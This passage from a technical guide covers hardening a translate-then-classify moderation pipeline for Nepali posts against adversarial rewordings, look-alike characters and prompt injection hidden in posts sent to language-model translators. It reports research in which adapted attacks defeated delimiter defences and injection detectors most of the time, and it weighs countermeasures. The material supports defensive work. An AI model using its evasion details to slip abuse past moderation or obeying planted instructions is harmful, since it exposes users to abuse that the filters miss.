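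They then tightened TextFooler's automatic rules until people agreed that its changes preserved meaning. This cut its success rate on five English datasets from 85–95% to 5–15%. Removing the stricter rule on word similarity restored most of the successful attacks, while switching off the new grammar check raised the success rate by less than two percentage points on every dataset. Strict automatic rules probably also block some valid rewordings, so the lower figures may understate the danger.

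For moderation, speakers of the source language should judge whether each altered post still means the same thing and whether it still breaks the rule. They should see only the source-language text, with unaltered posts mixed in. Bad grammar is no reason to reject an altered post, because many real posts contain mistakes and the intended readers may not care.

### Finding the faulty component

To find out what needs fixing, the operator can have a professional translate the altered posts from the 140 valid attacks into English and run the classifier on those translations. The operator also needs a bilingual reader to check whether the machine translations kept the abuse in abusive posts or added abuse to harmless ones. The table continues the invented example.

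| Machine translation | Classifier on the human translation | Posts | What to fix first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the relevant meaning | Right | 75 | The translator |
| Kept it in unusual English | Right | 20 | The classifier's training on translated text |
| Either | Wrong | 45 | The classifier |

In the last row, a perfect translator would not have been enough. Having a professional translate only 140 short posts costs little compared with replacing the wrong component.

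### Repeating the test with an informed attacker

After adding defences, the operator has to attack the pipeline again, and the new attackers should know what the defences are. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 defences for language models, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce forbidden content. Most of the original papers had reported near-zero success rates for attacks. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

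The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of old attacks, or automated searches that took no account of the defence. Automated searches can also miss weaknesses that people find. On a selection of these defences, one automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the more than 500 people who entered a competition collectively succeeded in all of them. Because the human result combines many people's attempts, it doesn't show that one person would do better than the automated search.

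For a fair comparison, the second test needs the same limit on attempts and the same meaning check as the first. Otherwise, a drop in the success rate could come from stricter judges. If 100 attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. That figure applies only to the kind of attack tested.

### Cleaning up the characters

The easiest defence is to clean and check the text before translation. A program replaces unusual versions of a character with the standard one, removes hidden control characters and looks for words that mix alphabets. Standard Unicode normalisation turns full-width Latin letters into ordinary ones but leaves a Cyrillic "а" unchanged, so the program also needs a table of look-alike characters.

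Cleaning the text catches most invisible characters and alphabet swaps, but it doesn't catch synonyms, slang or a swap between two real Chinese characters. It takes negligible computing power, but careless cleaning damages ordinary text. Nepali and other languages written in Devanagari use invisible joining characters to control how letters combine, so deleting every invisible character would alter correctly spelled words. It's safer to keep the original post, clean a copy and compare the labels the two versions get, using harmless native text as the test.

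Most of the evidence is about attacks rather than defenses. The experiments described earlier show that look-alike characters damage translations, but they did not measure how far cleaning the text alone would restore a classifier's accuracy.

### Keeping instructions apart from the text

A language model used as a translator needs protection against posts that contain instructions. The common approach is to mark where the post begins and ends and tell the model to translate everything inside. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) used this approach to translate test material, with a prompt that put the source text between labelled tags, told the model not to follow any instructions in it, and required the answer in a fixed format that a program can check.

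This takes almost no effort and should prevent some accidental failures, such as a model answering a question that someone posted. It won't stop a determined attacker. Nasr and colleagues tested two defences, one that marks off text with special delimiters and one that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The attack success rate was as low as 1% for a fixed set of attacks, but above 95% for attacks adapted to the defences. These tests involved assistants that use tools such as email, so the rates for translation may differ.

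In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published guidance titled *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. The agency concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable because language models, unlike databases, can't receive a command and a user's text separately.

A dedicated translator offers stronger separation because it has no general instructions to override. In tests by Miceli-Barone and Sun, only 73% of the outputs from general-purpose language models were in the right language when the models were given a plain contrary instruction, compared with practically all of the outputs from commercial translation services and specialised translation models. A dedicated translator may be less accurate, however, since GPT-4o often translated toxic comments better than NLLB did.

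A separate detector can screen posts for injected instructions. Nasr and colleagues got past three such detectors more than 90% of the time and past a fourth 71% of the time, using an attack that had access to each detector's confidence score. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. Blocked posts should go to a person, as refusals do.

### Checking for missing content

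After translation, simple checks can catch cases where the translator refused, answered the post instead of translating it, copied the source text or left out sentences. These checks compare lengths, identify the output language and look for typical refusal phrases. They miss single lost words, so an operator can add a list of slurs and threats in the source language. If a post contains a listed word but the classifier gives its English translation a low score, a person reads the post. This catches listed words that the translator dropped or softened, but it misses new ones. It also produces false alarms when people quote or discuss a slur.

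Guidelines that tell a language model to preserve profanity can make it refuse more translation requests. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025), a study of translating social media posts and similar text, tested guidelines that included this instruction. Llama 3.1 8B refused at most 3% of the requests in any collection without the guidelines and up to 8% with them. A translation model called Tower produced much the same text either way. An operator who asks a model to translate insults faithfully should therefore count refusals before and after changing the prompt.

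These checks take little computing power to run, and the main demand is on people's time to review the posts set aside. The evidence for counting refusals is stronger than the evidence for any particular length limit, which each operator has to set using its own translations.

### Translating back and comparing translators

The pipeline can check a translation by translating the English back into Nepali and comparing the result with the original post. If the first translation lost an insult, the back-translation should lack it too. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, use this idea to measure attacks on machine translation systems. They reason that a small change that ruins the translation should also ruin the back-translation.

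The check misses errors that are reversed when the text is translated back. In an earlier example, the Spanish for "my dealer isn't answering" became "my camel isn't answering". Translating that back gives "mi camello no contesta", which matches the original. A mistranslated name can also return to its original form. The check raises false alarms too, because a good translation may come back as a paraphrase. The extra translation roughly doubles the cost.

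One defence is to rewrite a text before classifying it. *Reformulation is All You Need* (2025) had a language model paraphrase, summarise or back-translate attacked texts, and all three methods reduced the effect of four standard attacks more than an earlier defence did. However, the attacks had targeted undefended models, so they were not adapted to the rewriting. When Bhandari and Chen included round-trip translation in the attacker's search, most of the resulting attacks still worked after a round trip through a language the search had not used. In translate-test, rewriting the English translation also cannot recover anything the translator dropped.

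Running each post through a second translator catches errors that only one of the two makes. The operator can classify both English versions and send the post to a reviewer if the labels differ. A dedicated translator and a language model make a sensible pair, since the dedicated translator is less likely to obey an instruction planted in the post and the language model may know more slang. The operator has to pay for both systems.

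Two translators can still be wrong about the same post. Wallace and colleagues trained two translators on separate halves of one dataset, and 11.5% of the attacks that worked on one also worked on the other. Zhang and colleagues also reported in 2021 that their attacks transferred well to the online translators of Baidu and Bing. A second translator therefore makes an attack harder, especially for a writer who can't test against them both, but some wordings will get past both.

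### Adding a direct classifier

A multilingual classifier that reads the original post can catch an insult that the translator lost. It also keeps working when a language-model translator refuses to translate a post or follows an instruction planted in it. The classifier needs its own threshold and testing, and for some languages no good classifier exists.

Its best-documented weakness is mixed-language text. When Tan and Joty's program mixed Hindi phrases into English sentences, XLM-R's accuracy fell to 61% with the Hindi in its own script and to 42% with the Hindi in Latin letters. The test was again XNLI, where models rely heavily on shared words that mixing languages removes, so a toxicity classifier may suffer less. An operator should still test on Nepali typed in Latin letters, because translation handles that badly too and both routes could fail on the same text.

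### The arithmetic of two routes

Suppose the pipeline flags a post if either the translated route or the direct classifier flags it. A single attacked wording passes the first route 40% of the time and the second 30% of the time. To escape, it has to pass both. If the failures are independent, the chance is

0.40 × 0.30 = 12%

If the sets of wordings that pass each route overlap as much as possible, every wording that passes the second route also passes the first, so 30% get through both. The first route then blocks nothing that the second wouldn't block alone.

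False positives add up instead. If the routes flag 2% and 3% of harmless posts and their errors are independent, the combined rate is

1 − (0.98 × 0.97) = 4.9%

| | Translated route | Direct route | Either flags, independent errors | Either flags, maximum overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked toxic posts that pass | 40% | 30% | 12% | 30% |
| Harmless posts flagged | 2% | 3% | 4.9% | 3% |
| False alarms among 9,900 harmless posts | 198 | 297 | 489 | 297 |

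The operator can measure the overlap by counting how many attacked posts pass both routes. Suppose that, of 1,000 attacked posts, 400 pass the translated route and 300 pass the direct one. About 120 passing both would suggest that the routes fail independently, while 300 would mean complete overlap.

Two routes that share a translator can't fail independently. If a translation omits an insult, two English classifiers that read it will probably both miss the insult. The direct classifier can also depend on the translator through its training data. PolyGuard's training set, for instance, was mostly machine-translated from English. If the translator can't translate a slang word, it will get the word wrong in a post and never use it in the translated training examples, so both routes can miss it. If both classifiers learned from the same English labels, they may also miss abuse that the labels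 hardly cover, such as caste insults.

Even independent routes give limited protection against an attacker who keeps trying new wordings. If each wording has a separate 12% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 72% of the time. An attacker who can see both results can also search for a wording that passes both, which makes the failures less independent than they were in the test.

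The either-route rule also makes it easier for an attacker to get harmless text flagged, because the attacker needs to fool only one route. If such attacks fool one route on 20% of posts and the other on 10%, and the failures are independent, 28% of the posts are flagged. When wrongly removing a post would do serious harm, posts on which the routes disagree should go to a reviewer instead of being removed automatically.

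### Training on attacked translations

The operator can train the classifier on the successful attacks by translating the altered posts and keeping the labels that speakers confirmed. This may teach the classifier to recognise abuse in odd English.

Training on translated examples can't restore abuse that the translation has lost, and it can make the classifier worse. If a threat is translated as "Monkey", training the classifier to call "Monkey" toxic would make it flag harmless posts about animals. Only translations that still contain the abuse belong in the training data, so speakers of the original language have to check each translation against the original. This makes the method more expensive than ordinary round-trip training.

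Results from English and multilingual classifiers are mixed. Morris and colleagues added 7,382 altered film reviews to a classifier's training data, but it was not significantly more robust when they attacked it again, and its accuracy on ordinary reviews fell slightly. Tan and Joty had more success with mixed-language text, using the smaller version of XLM-R. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

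| Training data | Ordinary text | Old attacks | New attacks on the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 74.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| English and full translations | 77.3 | 29.4 | 7.0 |
| English and mixed-language sentences | 77.1 | 50.2 | 12.6 |

When the program attacked the retrained model directly, accuracy was still only 12.6%. An operator who tested only the old attacks would miss this and conclude that training had solved half the problem. The gain on ordinary text probably came from training on more languages, since plain translations gave the same improvement.

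### Limiting queries and hiding scores

Limits on how often someone can post or use a moderation service slow down an attacker who tests wordings on the live pipeline. How much they help depends on the attacker's search method. In experiments by Morris and colleagues, TextFooler's simple search needed an average of 27 to 77 queries per text, depending on how strict the rules were. A genetic algorithm, which combines and varies many candidates, needed between 3,200 and 4,400 and was only slightly more successful. A limit of 100 queries a day would therefore block the genetic algorithm but barely affect TextFooler's search.

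Both searches used the classifier's scores, as ACT does, so returning only a label makes the attacker's work harder. But it also prevents legitimate customers of a moderation service from setting their own thresholds. Neither measure affects someone who practises on a public translator or a copy of one, or who spreads the attempts over many accounts.

A more specific signal is a series of nearly identical posts from the same account, with the early ones blocked and the last one allowed. The operator can compare posts in the source language and send the last one to a reviewer. People also reword blocked posts for innocent reasons, so the pattern doesn't justify a penalty by itself.

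### Review in the source language

A reviewer who reads Nepali can catch an insult that the translation dropped or a greeting that it turned into a threat. No automatic check covers as many kinds of error. The translation and its score can appear beside the post, but the reviewer should read the original first so that a fluent mistranslation doesn't influence their judgement.

Reviewers see only the posts that the pipeline sends them, so a successful attack reaches them only if the operator also samples posts that passed. Even native speakers can miss a local code word or misunderstand an unfamiliar dialect, and they may disagree about what breaks a rule.

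Source-language review is the most expensive defence, especially across many languages. In the example above, two independent routes produce about 490 false alarms per 10,000 posts, which take about four hours to review at 30 seconds each. The evidence for source-language review comes mainly from failures of its alternative, such as the English-speaking reviewers who saw only "Monkey", rather than from controlled trials comparing whole pipelines.

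### Acceptance checklist

A use is low-stakes if an error does little harm and is easy to reverse, as when a shop sorts reviews by topic. It is high-stakes if an error could silence someone, lead to an arrest or cause a threat to be missed. The amounts below are starting points that operators can adjust.

| Check | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | Record them all | Also retranslate fixed posts weekly and retest after changes |
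| Ordinary accuracy | About 300 native posts | Enough harmful posts to estimate recall within 5 points, with separate results for dialects and Latin spelling |
| Attack test | One bilingual tester for a day | Several testers who know the defences |
| Meaning check | One speaker | Three speakers who don't see the translation |
| Failed translations | Count them and keep them out of the results | Send every one to a reviewer |
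| Routes | One is enough | A translated and a direct route, with measured overlap |
| Final decision | The pipeline | A person who reads the source language |
| Don't deploy if | Errors cost more than the sorting saves | Attacks exceed a limit set before the test, or no qualified reviewer is available |
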